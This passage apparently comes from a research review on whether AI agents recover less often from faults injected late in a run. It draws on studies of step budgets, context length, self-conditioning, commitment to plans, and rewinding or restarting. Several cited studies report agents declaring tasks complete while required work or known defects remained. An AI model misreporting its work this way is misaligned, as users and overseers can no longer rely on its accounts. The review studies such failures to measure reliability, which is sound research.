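| 50 | 34% | 34% | 23% |
| 45 | 14% | 14% | 14% |

Cutting the budget from 77 steps to 60 lowers recovery from the earliest fault by 23 points and doesn't change recovery from the latest. Agents that notice the late fault do so within 5 steps, so the repair takes few steps. With a budget of 45 steps, the injection point has no effect. Two studies with the same agent and faults could therefore find different effects of injection point on recovery because one allowed more steps.

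### Agents that stop with steps to spare

Many agents leave much of their budget unused when they fail. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested coding agents that build on their own code over a series of stages. Only 12% of failed stages ran to within five minutes of the time limit. In 52% of failed stages, the agent reported the stage complete without naming a failing check or missing requirement. In many failures, the agent had evidence of the defect but explained it away or stopped anyway.

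The pattern is similar in other kinds of work. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents handle cases on behalf of patients, 71% of 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work was still open, and 21% reached the 150-action limit. In *CURA* (2026), a computer-use agent claimed completion in 64 of its 71 failures and ran out of steps in six. A weaker agent with 7 billion parameters instead reached the 100-step cap in 147 runs.

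*Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) reports that 65.6% of runs on the AutoLab benchmark ended because the agent stopped, at a median of 32% of the budget. Agents tended to stop after a submission, whether or not the work was still improving. The last submission was the run's best so far only 26% of the time, compared with 47% for the other submissions in the same runs. A silent fault planted shortly before a submission would therefore often go unnoticed, however many steps remained in the budget.

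Robot puzzles are an exception. In *RoboARC* (2026), three agents, Astra, Sol and Argon, used up the budget in 82% to 94% of their failed runs, and Astra and Sol had the highest success rates of the agents tested. Opus 5.5, DeepSeek and GLM used up the budget in only 1% to 14% of their failed runs and gave up in 54% to 86%, most often saying that time was running out. An unsolved physical puzzle may be harder to mistake for a finished one than a program with a hidden bug. For agents that keep trying, a larger budget could well help.

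All of these failures occurred naturally, and none of the studies injected a fault at a chosen step. The results suggest that finishing too early is often a bigger obstacle to recovery than running out of steps, but they don't show how large the effect is for late faults.

### How long recovery takes

Most recoveries are short enough to fit into the end of a run. In the runs studied by Duan et al. and Zhao et al., the median recovery took between two and five steps, so an agent could often recover with only five steps left. Only the longest recoveries use much of the step budget.

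Duan and colleagues found recovery more common on desktop tasks (54.8% of errors) than on web tasks (32.8%). They also compare models, but they don't report recovery by the step at which the error occurred. Such a breakdown would make late errors look harder to fix than early ones even if agents were equally good at fixing both, because they count an error as recovered only if the agent removes it before the recorded run ends. An error that takes ten steps to fix would count as recovered if it arose at step 5 of a 40-step run, but not if it arose at step 35.

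A late error might be easier to recover from if the agent has already fixed one of the same type. In their data, agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type in the same run, but from only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. The agent may have learned from the first repair, or it may already have been good at fixing that type of error, since the comparison includes only runs in which it had fixed one.

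Removing errors did not guarantee that the agent completed the task:

| Labelled errors the agent removed | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| All | 60.0% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| None | 20.6% |

A run needs at least two errors to be in the middle group but only one to be in either of the others. This biases the comparison against the middle group, which looks no better than the last. The 40% failure rate in the top group could be due to a lack of steps, lasting damage or problems that the labels missed. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

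Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, varied the delay directly. They took failed desktop runs, identified the action that caused each failure, and replayed the run to a chosen number of steps after that action, where a new agent took over. The 50-step limit included the replayed steps, so a longer delay also left the new agent fewer steps.

The 12 agents tested succeeded 32% of the time on average when they took over one step after the error, 25% after three steps and 23% after five. The paper also reports an average of 41% for a delay of zero, but it describes that condition in one place as the state just after the error and in another as a starting point with no error.

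Losing four of 50 steps probably explains little of the fall from 32% to 23%. Qwen3-VL-Plus scored 12.6 points lower with a delay of five steps than with a delay of one. On the ordinary OSWorld desktop tasks, the same model gained only 2.1 points when its step limit rose from 15 to at least 50. The comparison is rough because runs that start from an error may need more steps than ordinary ones. Bu and colleagues suggest that the fall occurs because the environment drifts further from the goal and the faulty history misleads the agent.

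A robot experiment in *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) also suggests that delay harms recovery in ways other than using up steps. After a planted disturbance, a recovery method succeeded in 73.3% of runs when it started on time and 58.3% when it started 40 steps late, even though the recovery window was the same. These are small control steps of a robot arm, much shorter than a language-model agent's steps.

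### Limits on errors and repair attempts

Some budgets limit failed actions instead of steps, and the strictest end the run after one failure. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* includes faults that make a model produce a long stream of text with no valid action. The test software then stops the run for lack of progress, so recovery is zero regardless of when the fault occurs. Malformed tool calls let the run continue, and agents recovered from between 3.3% and 25.9% of them.

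Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, estimated the effect of a stricter limit on failed tool calls. Their customer-service benchmark normally ends a run after ten. They tested the model Gemma-4-31B with its original 16-bit weights and with weights compressed to 4 bits. On the telecom tasks, the compressed version made 3.64 failed calls per run against 1.45 for the original, but the two completed almost the same share of tasks (65% and 67%).

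The researchers then rescored the recorded runs, counting a run as successful only if it had at most two failed calls. The original model's success rate fell by 10 points and the compressed model's by 25. This is a projection, and an agent actually limited to two failed calls might act more carefully.

If a run fails when its errors exceed a limit, a planted tool error adds one to the total wherever it occurs, so the limit by itself does not make early faults more or less harmful than late ones. Position would matter if an early fault led the agent to make further errors or become more cautious.

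In *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?*, Anand, Wang and Du (2026) varied the allowance in a much simpler setting. Each task has eight operations, and for each one the agent must choose the right option out of four or eight. A wrong choice returns an error and changes nothing else. The agents are short programs that guess, not language models. One type remembers which options have failed for the current operation, and the other does not.

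| Wrong choices allowed | Success, remembers failed options | Success, does not remember |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| 56 | 100% | 78.6% |

The first result in the bottom row is mathematically certain because, with eight options, a program that never repeats a wrong choice can make at most seven wrong choices per operation, or 56 in all. The program averaged about 28 calls per task, compared with eight for one that always chose the right option.

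A wrong choice here is noticed immediately, needs no undoing and destroys no work. It uses one call whether it happens at the first operation or the last, so the experiment can show how much a larger allowance helps but can't produce a timing effect. Anand and colleagues also ran small tests with language models, but those allowed no retries.

The kind of repair matters most when few attempts are allowed. Babu and Agrawal injected faults into tools and varied the number of recovery attempts. With one attempt, a system that matched the repair to the likely cause succeeded on 94.0% of tasks, compared with 88.2% for replanning the whole task and 85.3% for retrying. The gaps were smaller at every higher limit they tested. In *DrSai* (2026), which applies agents to physics analysis, most models did better as the retry limit rose from one to nine, but those that nearly always succeeded within a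 single attempt had little room to improve. Neither study compared early faults with late ones.

### Equal steps after every fault

An experimenter can separate a fault's position from the number of steps left by restarting the step count when the fault occurs. Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026) did this with simulated robots in *RoboStep*. They put a grasped object back on the table or moved the target by 16 centimetres, then gave the robot 120 further control steps. The robot's controller receives a number indicating the current stage of the task. If this number stayed the same after the disturbance, the controller continued as if the earlier stage were still complete.

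The robots recovered in 3 of 200 runs when the stage number was left unchanged, and in 152 when a second model compared camera images and could set the number back. The second model made the correction within ten control steps in 199 of the runs. Both versions had the same 120 steps, so the difference came from detecting that earlier progress had been lost. However, each task was disturbed at one fixed stage, so the experiment doesn't compare early faults with late ones.

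*Lost in Recovery* (2026) gives computer-use agents a separate step limit for recovery. When a detector reports an error, a recovery agent gets ten steps per attempt, and these don't count against the main agent's limit. A late error therefore gets as many recovery steps as an early one. But the main agent has to redo any lost work within its own limit, so it is still at a disadvantage after a late fault that destroys much of the earlier work.

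None of these experiments varied the injection point and the number of remaining steps independently. In the 40-step example, an experiment could do this by restoring the run to steps 5, 20 and 35 and testing each fault under two rules. The first would keep the overall limit of 60 steps, leaving 55, 40 and 25 steps after the fault, and the second would allow 55 steps after every fault. If agents recovered less often from late faults only under the first rule, the shortage of steps would be the cause.

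Even with equal limits, some agents would use fewer steps than others. Under the second rule, an agent could repair a fault at step 35 that destroys all earlier work, because it would need 42 more steps and have 55. It would still fail to recover from a silent fault at step 35 that takes 15 steps to notice, because it would submit its work at step 40. To test for the effect of early submission, the experimenter could refuse the first submission in every run and have the agent spend a fixed number of steps checking its work. The clean runs would need the same treatment, because a request to check may hint that something is wrong.

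## Context length and commitment to a plan

By step 35, the agent in the settings-file example has a long context that probably contains a few of its own mistakes, and it has followed one plan for most of the run. The context length, the mistakes and the commitment to the plan could each make the agent worse at handling a false path.

These causes lead to different predictions. If length is the cause, a late fault should do more harm even in a run with no earlier errors. If earlier errors are the cause, how late the fault occurs should matter only in runs that contain such errors. Attachment to a plan should matter mainly for faults that force the agent to change the plan, and much less for those it can fix by repeating a call.

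An agent can also work through a long task with many steps using a short context if its software keeps summarising or discarding the history, as Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers.

### Length without errors

Extra text can lower a model's performance even when nothing in it is misleading. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on maths, question answering and coding. Performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, although the models could still retrieve everything they needed. It also fell when the extra text was just blank space, and when it was masked so that the models could attend only to the relevant text.

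In tasks with many parts, context length seems to explain less of the decline in performance. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) gave models many items in one prompt, and performance declined as the number of items rose. Adding meaningless sentences to lengthen each item from about 136 tokens (words or parts of words) to 326 hardly changed the results.

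*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared normal, padded and compressed contexts on tasks of increasing length. With a normal context, the odds of success fell by 36% each time the number of steps doubled. The drop was 33% with padding, a difference from the normal context that could easily be due to chance, and 50% with compression. The researchers conclude that the number of dependent steps drives the decline. Padding lowered success at every task length tested, but it didn't make success fall faster as tasks got longer. Compression may have made the decline steeper by removing information that the agent needed later.

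In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) scored different parts of a long task separately. He gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning mode off, 400 short records to process one at a time. For each record, it had to write a running count, add two numbers and report whether it had seen the record's code before. In 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, the model never got the count wrong, although its context kept growing.

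When Serval placed a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs. The block made the input only 14% longer at step 100, and a shorter block that listed the codes already seen appeared to do more damage, so the total amount of text can't explain these failures. The block may have caused them by separating each new record from the last count the model had written.

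The model did make errors in recognising repeated codes more often after step 200, on 1.1% of steps compared with about 0.2% before. But the increase came from codes it had last seen at least 150 steps earlier and from new codes it wrongly reported as repeats. When the code had appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed 7 of 120 repeats before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it. If agents behave similarly, the distance between a fault and the evidence against it could matter more than the number of steps before the fault. An agent that saw the correct settings path at step 3 might more easily use it to reject a false path injected at step 5 than one injected at step 35.

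Much longer runs also fail for reasons other than a full context. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. The Decoder reports that every model tested had some runs that went wrong. Typically, the agent misread its situation, for example by believing that an order had arrived when it hadn't, and then got stuck in a loop or abandoned the task. Agents rarely recovered, and these failures occurred regardless of the size of the context window (the maximum amount of text a model can read at once).

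The mistaken belief about an order resembles a silent fault, but it arose naturally, and nobody controlled its timing. The successor benchmark comes closer to fault injection, with adversarial suppliers and delayed deliveries over a full simulated year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. But the benchmark's main score averages five complete runs, so it can't show whether agents recover better from early disruptions than from late ones.

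### Errors already in the context

Self-conditioning is a model's tendency to make more errors when its context already contains its own errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separated this effect from the effect of context length using a running-sum task. The model has a dictionary that gives each word a number between −99 and 99. At each turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to the total. The task requires no planning and no knowledge beyond the dictionary.

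A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Otherwise a single mistake would make every later turn count as an error. The task was still hard for models that answered without reasoning first. Even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the main test, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

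The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history was entirely correct, any drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 had to come from the length of the context. Smaller models got worse in this condition, while models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect. When the researchers raised the share of wrong answers, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, even for the largest models.

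Sinha and colleagues varied the overall share of errors in the history, not the position of a single error, so their results don't show whether an early or a late planted fault would cause more new errors. One wrong result is a fifth of the history at step 5 and about 3% at step 35. If a model responds to the share of errors in its context, the early fault should cause more new errors. But a late fault is more likely to join a history that already contains natural errors.

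A single fault can also persist without causing any new mistakes. In another experiment, Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's own answers at about step 100. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the wrong number 16 to 20 steps later. Each of those steps would be correct under Sinha and colleagues' scoring rule, because the model kept adding one. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before every later record, the model returned to the correct number within two steps in all 20 runs. A planted fault can thus do harm by giving the agent a wrong value to carry forward, by causing further errors, or both.

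### What reasoning changes

With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models in the running-total task no longer showed self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern in their context, or that removing earlier reasoning from the context may have let them treat each turn afresh. The reasoning that the researchers inspected did not refer back to earlier answers. An agent often can't ignore its history like this, because its next action depends on what it has already done.

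Asking models to recheck their total at every turn worked less well. It helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner and accuracy then collapsed. It made little difference to the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made mistakes in the check itself.

Later work shows that reasoning doesn't protect models from every kind of error in their context. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models a problem together with one or two wrong attempts at it, and told them to check each attempt before solving the problem themselves. These were some of the results on 13 harder problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts per problem:

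| Model | No earlier attempt | One wrong attempt in the context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% |

The strongest models lost little, and on the 2024 edition of the same competition GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. Qwen3-32B lost 24 points here, although the Qwen3 reasoning models had ignored wrong answers in the running-total task. The difference may arise because a failed attempt gives the model a complete approach to the problem it is now trying to solve, while a wrong total from an earlier turn gives it no argument to follow.

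Cheng and colleagues measured this influence in a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24. After seeing a wrong attempt, the models wrote solutions that were closer to it in structure than those they wrote without seeing it. Telling the models that the attempt was wrong did not remove the effect. An error message might therefore reveal a fault to an agent without stopping the fault from influencing its next attempt.

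Nobody has shown how often self-conditioning occurs in ordinary agent runs. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three benchmarks, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes until the run failed. They estimated that about 20% of failures in GAIA (research questions that need tools), 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) and 33% in WebShop (online shopping) resembled self-conditioning. In one WebShop run, for example, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

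But an agent may also repeat itself because the task is too hard for it or because its tools never return what it needs. The percentages measure how common the pattern was. Showing that the earlier errors caused the failure would require a rerun without them. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label failures in more than 3,100 runs. Planning and memory failures came to dominate as tasks got longer, and "history error accumulation" was a separate category. These labels also don't show whether a run would have gone better with a different history.

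### Agents that start from a failed run

Agents leave errors in their environment as well as in their context. Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) measured the combined effect. The company had GPT-4o-mini attempt command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, kept the runs that failed, and had stronger models continue from the state GPT-4o-mini left. These stronger models averaged 26.3% on the original tasks and 11.2% when they started from a failed run.

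Some of that fall may be due to the choice of tasks, since the ones GPT-4o-mini failed are probably harder than average. The ranking of the five models also changed. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest on the original tasks, at 34.8%, but came third when starting from failed runs. GPT-5 came first from failed runs, despite scoring only 20.2% on the original tasks. Letta concludes that recovery is a separate ability from solving a task from a clean start, but five models is a small sample for that conclusion.

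Letta also varied how much the new agent knew about the failed run. Agents did best when they received only the environment, worse when they also received a summary of the earlier actions, and worst with the full list of actions. The damaged environment was the same in each case, so the history must have made the difference. But the full list is both longer than the summary and more explicit about the wrong approach, so the result doesn't show how much of the harm came from length and how much from the errors. The agents can't have been sticking to their own choices, because another model had taken the earlier actions.

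### A clean history and a wrong environment

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, found that removing errors from an agent's context can do harm. Their agents fill a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the correct value for each square. The researchers took 319 runs that were two-thirds complete and in which the agent had entered a wrong value. They changed the history, left the wrong value in the grid, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue for up to 24 steps.

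| Change to the history | Target squares correct at the end |
| --- | --- |
| None, apart from filler text | 50.1% |
| A note with no useful information | 50.6% |
| A note that identified the error and gave the correct value | 65.8% |
| The error rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 43.7% |

The targets were the next two or three squares that still lacked their correct value, usually including the wrong one. Adding the uninformative note had no clear effect, so the gain from the truthful note did not come from the extra text. The false correction removed the error from the history and supplied the right value, yet it lowered the score by 6.4 points. Part of this loss may occur because the agent treats the square as finished and doesn't return to it. About two-thirds of the loss came from other squares, and the researchers have no explanation for that part.

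In this experiment, the recorded error was more useful to the agent than a clean history that no longer matched the grid. The running-total task had no environment outside the text, so Sinha and colleagues could correct a model's history without leaving a mistake elsewhere. To test the effect of past errors on an agent, a researcher has to correct them in both the history and the environment.

A second experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues used AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps with a shared database. They stopped each run at the first step that changed the database, and varied separately whether the change was really there and whether the tool had reported success or failure. The table shows how often the two models went on to complete the task:

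| State of the database | Tool reported success | Tool reported failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change missing | 28.5% | 45.4% |
| Change present | 48.8% | 38.5% |

A missing change is a silent fault when the tool reports success and a loud fault when it reports failure. Hiding the failure therefore lowered performance by 17 points at the same step of the same run. Agents did almost as well with the loud fault (45.4%) as when the change had gone through and the tool reported success (48.8%). However, the messages differed in more than accuracy, because the failure message also included an explicit statement that no data had changed, which may have helped agents decide what to do next.

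Both experiments placed the fault at one point per run, so they can't show whether a misleading history becomes more harmful deeper into a run. They do give a reason to expect that it does. A late fault comes after more reports of finished work, and an agent that relies on those reports may have less reason to check again.

### Persistence and sunk costs

An agent that continues with a failing plan may be overcommitted to it, or it may be making the right choice. Suppose it discovers a flaw at step 20, when finishing the current plan would take 20 more steps plus 10 for repairs, and a new plan would take 25. It should switch. If it discovers the same flaw at step 35, finishing would take only 5 more steps plus 10 for repairs, so it should continue. The steps already taken are irrelevant in both cases. Persistence late in a run is therefore evidence of overcommitment only if switching would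 have taken fewer steps.

Researchers who study people call persistence with a failing course of action "escalation of commitment." *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), which applies the idea to language models, lists several explanations: sunk costs, the sense that the project is nearly complete, and personal responsibility for the original choice. Sunk costs and nearness to completion both increase during a run. Responsibility depends on who made the choice, which an experimenter can change without changing anything else.

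*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes a test in which a model reads about a past decision and evidence that it was wrong, then rates its intention to change course. One version attributes the decision to the model and the other to somebody else. The test counts it as bias if the model is more reluctant to reverse its own decision.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used repeated choices instead of a single question to estimate how attractive an alternative had to become before a participant was as likely to abandon a goal as to persist with it. People tend to persist with a goal long after it has stopped being the best option, and language models matched this to varying degrees. Qwen3-32B had a similar bias towards persisting but completed fewer goals than people did, possibly because it chose worse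 options after it switched.

These tests examine choices in short artificial tasks with no files, tools or planted fault, so they don't show whether agents become more attached to a plan as they work on it. The semantic commitment that Zhang, Wu and colleagues proposed for written reasoning leaves the same question open. Responsibility for the earlier text seems unimportant in that setting, since QwQ-32B recovered in nearly all cases regardless of which model had written the beginning of the reasoning.

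*AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (Shahnovsky and Dror, 2026) provides indirect evidence about plans. It compares two web agents, both using GPT-4o-mini, on 812 tasks from the WebArena benchmark. One agent chose each action after seeing the current page. The other wrote a complete plan at the start and saw that plan again before every action. The step-by-step agent recovered from 36% of its deviations, compared with 31% for the agent with a plan, and completed 38.4% of the tasks, compared with 36.3%.

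Here a deviation is any step that doesn't match the next step in a human's solution, and a recovery is a later step that does, so neither necessarily involves an error. Even in the tasks it completed, the planning agent matched only 63% of the human steps, compared with 89% for the step-by-step agent, so some of its deviations were probably valid alternative routes. Its plans also missed steps that a person would notice only after opening the page. Neither agent received a planted fault, and the 5-point difference could reflect poor plans or a different route as easily as a reluctance to change course.

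### When a fault forces a new route

Zhu and colleagues tested changes of plan more directly in *When Tools Fail*, since a retry clears their transient faults but not their permanent ones. The researchers gave nine models 400 tasks with up to 25 steps each and planted each kind of fault on a tool that the task normally needed. The table gives average local recovery when the prompt warned that tools might fail:

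| | Transient fault | Permanent fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loud | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Silent | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Making a loud fault permanent lowered recovery by 43 points. Commitment to the original plan could contribute, but working out a new route is also harder than retrying. Recovery was highest when the agent could simply substitute one tool for another, and it declined as the alternatives became more complex. This pattern is consistent with agents failing because a new route was hard to find, but it doesn't rule out commitment to the original plan as a cause.

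For silent faults, a permanent fault made less difference because most agents failed to recover even from a transient one. If an agent hasn't noticed the problem, its persistence can't count as commitment to a plan. The warning in the prompt supports this reading, as it raised the share of tasks completed after a silent transient fault from 7% to 43% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 6% to 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both models could evidently change course more often when warned that a tool might be wrong.

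Across the six open models, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of 17.9 points on tasks without faults but only 4.9 points in recovery. Zhu and colleagues tied their faults to particular tools rather than to chosen points in a run, so they can't show whether it becomes harder to change plans as a run goes on.

### Tests that separate the causes

An experimenter could separate length, earlier errors and commitment by planting the same fault at steps 5 and 35, allowing the same number of steps afterwards, and changing one thing at a time. Suppose agents recover less often from the late fault. Each cause then predicts a different set of results:

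| Change to the run | If length is the cause | If earlier errors are the cause | If attachment to its own plan is the cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pad the early history with harmless text until it is as long as the late one | Early recovery falls | No change | No change |
| Correct the agent's earlier mistakes in the late history and in the environment | No change | Late recovery rises | No change |
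| Present the late history as another agent's work | No change | Little change | Late recovery rises |
| Give a fresh agent the late environment without the history | Late recovery rises | Late recovery rises | Late recovery rises |

Serval's experiment shows that a small block of text can do great damage if it comes before every step, so the experimenter should add the padding in several ways, including as one long block near the start. The corrected history has to describe the environment accurately, or it will introduce a new silent fault like the one in Pakhomov and colleagues' grid.

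Presenting the history as another agent's work removes responsibility for the plan but leaves the finished work in place, so an agent might still continue because the project looks nearly complete. The experimenter could test for this by keeping the number of remaining steps constant and changing only how much work the history shows as done. The "little change" for earlier errors is also a prediction, based on *Contextual Drag* and Recovery-Bench, where other models' failed attempts were enough to lower performance.

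A fresh agent loses the entire history, including information it may need, such as the correct path the earlier agent had already used. *ContinuityBench* is suited to measuring this because it interrupts runs at controlled points, resumes them from the live environment, and varies what the new agent receives across three levels, the lowest of which is no earlier context. An experimenter could add the same false path at each interruption. If fresh agents without any history still recovered less often at step 35 than at step 5, the cause would have to lie in the environment or the remaining task.

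## Whether to rewind, correct or restart at different points

An agent that may have encountered a fault can continue, query the environment again to refresh its observation, or receive a correction from outside. More drastically, it can rewind to a state before the fault or restart the whole task.

In the settings-file example, suppose the agent either receives the false path at step 5 and notices at step 8, or receives it at step 35 and notices at step 37:

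| Response | Steps discarded, early fault | Steps discarded, late fault | What may still need repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | 0 | 0 | The false belief and any work built on it |
| Refresh | 0 | 0 | Work built on the fault, and the belief if the new observation doesn't expose it |
| Correction | 0 | 0 | Work built on the fault |
| Rewind to just before the fault | 4 | 3 | Nothing |
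| Restart | 8 | 37 | Nothing |

Restarting discards 4 more steps than rewinding after the early fault and 34 more after the late one, because restarting also discards the work done before the fault.

The choice between rewinding and correcting depends more on the delay before the agent notices the fault. If the agent notices the early fault only at step 31, rewinding discards 27 steps, some of which may not have depended on the false path. Correcting keeps that work, but the agent then has to find and change the parts that did depend on the path.

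After a restart, the agent may also make new mistakes in work it had already done correctly. If each repeated step had a 2% chance of a mistake that ruins the run, the agent would get through 4 steps safely 92% of the time, but through 34 only 50% of the time.

### The cheapest response after early and late failures

*Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three responses to early and late tool failures, measuring the energy used for each task completed. A rollback repeats only the interrupted turn, and a restart repeats more of the work. A resume leaves the error notice in the context and restores the tools to just before the failed call. The table shows how much less energy a rollback used on the study's main model, with 95% confidence intervals:

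| Comparison | Early failure | Late failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rollback against restart | 2.9% less (−9.7 to 13.2) | 20.2% less (6.8 to 31.2) |
| Rollback against resume | 22.5% less (1.1 to 42.6) | 3.6% less (−21.0 to 24.5) |

Based on these figures, a restart used about 20% less energy per completed task than a resume after an early failure, but about 21% more after a late one. Restarting early may use less energy because it discards little work and removes an error notice that would otherwise stay in the context for most of the run, though the comparison doesn't test this explanation. Energy per completed task depends on both the energy used per attempt and the chance of success, so a change in either could account for the differences.

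Rollback was a safe choice at both points. On average, it used 6.5% more energy than the lowest-energy response for each combination of failure type and point in the run, compared with 15.2% more for resume and 18.7% more for restart.

*AndroidFlux* found a different shift in its phone experiments, where rewinding helped more after early errors and a good recovery action helped more after later ones. Each rewind went back to just before the error, so the number of steps discarded can't explain the shift.

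### How far back to go

*Lost in Recovery* tested several rewind points on desktop tasks that the agent EvoCUA-32B had failed. Another model, Qwen3.6-Plus, marked the step where each run first went wrong. The researchers then rebuilt the run at a chosen step by replaying its saved actions, and had EvoCUA-32B continue from there five times. They compared four starting points on 83 failed runs:

- the beginning of the task
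- one step before the marked error
- a random step before the marked error
- a step that Qwen3.6-Plus chose as the best place to resume

All three partial rewinds beat restarting, as measured by the share of tasks the agent completed at least once within a set number of attempts, from one to five. Their advantage was largest when the agent had few attempts and narrowed as the number rose, because repeated restarts also gave the agent more chances to succeed.

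Rewinding to a random point worked better than restarting, so keeping part of the earlier work seems to help even when the rewind point isn't carefully chosen. The method still needed a rough estimate of where the run went wrong, because rewinding to a point after the error leaves the error in place.

The study pools results from early and late errors. If a run went wrong at step 2, rewinding to one step before the error is almost the same as restarting, so the two should give similar results. The advantage of rewinding therefore probably comes mostly from runs that went wrong later, but confirming this would require separate results for early and late errors.

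Other systems choose the rewind point by looking for the decision that committed the agent to a failing course. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), a model first selects a range of saved states. The latest must come before that decision, and the range should extend further back only if doing so gives the agent a materially different choice. A second step picks one state from the range, skipping any that have already led to a dead end. Under this rule, a late fault doesn't need a longer rewind than an early one unless the agent took longer to notice it.

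A rewound agent may repeat its mistake if it forgets the failed attempt. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and the environment together but keeps a separate memory of earlier attempts. Restoring both together also avoids the mismatch between history and environment that misled the agents in Pakhomov and colleagues' grid experiment.

### When the agent has to rewind by itself

Exact replay is often impossible outside a test, for example on a live website. The agent then has to undo its actions one by one. *Lost in Recovery* measured what happens when a detector reports an error and the model tries to restore the earlier state itself:

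| Model | Tasks completed without rewinding | Tasks completed with rewinding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% | 15.7% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% | 51.6% |

Each figure averages only two runs of the benchmark, and the changes are small compared with the variation between runs. EvoCUA-32B did better from a partial rewind than from a restart when the researchers restored the state for it. But it was very poor at restoring a state by itself, so its attempts could easily have made things worse. In one failed restoration, a terminal window covered the font menu, and the agent kept acting as if the menu were open.

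The longer the agent takes to notice a fault, the more actions it may have to undo by hand.

### Delay after the fault and position in the run

The delay before an agent notices a fault is a separate variable from the fault's position in the run. An agent can take three steps to notice a fault whether it occurs at step 5 or step 35. Experiments that vary the delay show only how much it matters to respond quickly, though they are easy to mistake for evidence about early and late faults.

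*Back to the Familiar Future* tests a recovery method on a simulated robot after shifting its gripper, moving an object or tipping one over. Recovery begins either immediately after the disturbance or after a delay. The method generates images of how the task should progress before the robot starts, then gives the robot one of these images as a goal after the disturbance.

| Delay before recovery starts | Success |
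| --- | --- |
| 0 control steps | 73.3% |
| 10 | 65.8% |
| 20 | 60.0% |
| 30 | 61.7% |
| 40 | 58.3% |
| No recovery method | 58.3% |

Most of the benefit disappears within 20 steps, and after 40 the method does no better than leaving the robot alone. The small rise at 30 steps amounts to two runs out of 120. The disturbances clustered around the moment the robot grasps an object, so these figures don't show how recovery changes when the disturbance itself comes earlier or later in the task.

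Detection matters for the same reason. Across four sets of tasks, the robots succeeded 56.3% of the time without the recovery method and 74.0% when it started at the known time of the disturbance. When a detector chose the starting time, they succeeded 64.4% of the time, so imperfect detection removed more than half of the gain.

The desktop agents tested by Bu and colleagues likewise did worse when they took over later after an error. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026), a study of written reasoning, corrected models by editing their internal activations. The edits rescued 62.9% of wrong lines of reasoning when made in the first of five stages, and 24.9% when made in the last. Late edits usually follow more wrong reasoning, so this result doesn't separate the effect of delay after an error from the effect of position in the text.

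### Refreshing a stale observation

A refresh discards no work, but it can cause failures in runs that would otherwise succeed, as Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*.

The agent, Qwen3-14B, carried out household tasks in ALFWorld. After 25% of the actions in each task's clean run, the harness altered what the agent saw without changing the environment. It replaced the current observation with either a stale one from one or two actions earlier or a message that the observation was unavailable. On 75 tasks with no refresh, the agent succeeded in 81.3% of clean runs, 72.0% of runs with a missing observation and 60.0% of runs with one that was two actions old. The missing observation, a loud fault, therefore did less harm than the silent fault of a two-action-old observation at the same point in the run.

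To test recovery, the researchers let the agent take 0, 1, 2 or 4 more actions, then continued from the same state with and without a refresh (an extra "look" command). A rescue is a run that succeeds only with the refresh, and a harm is one that succeeds only without it.

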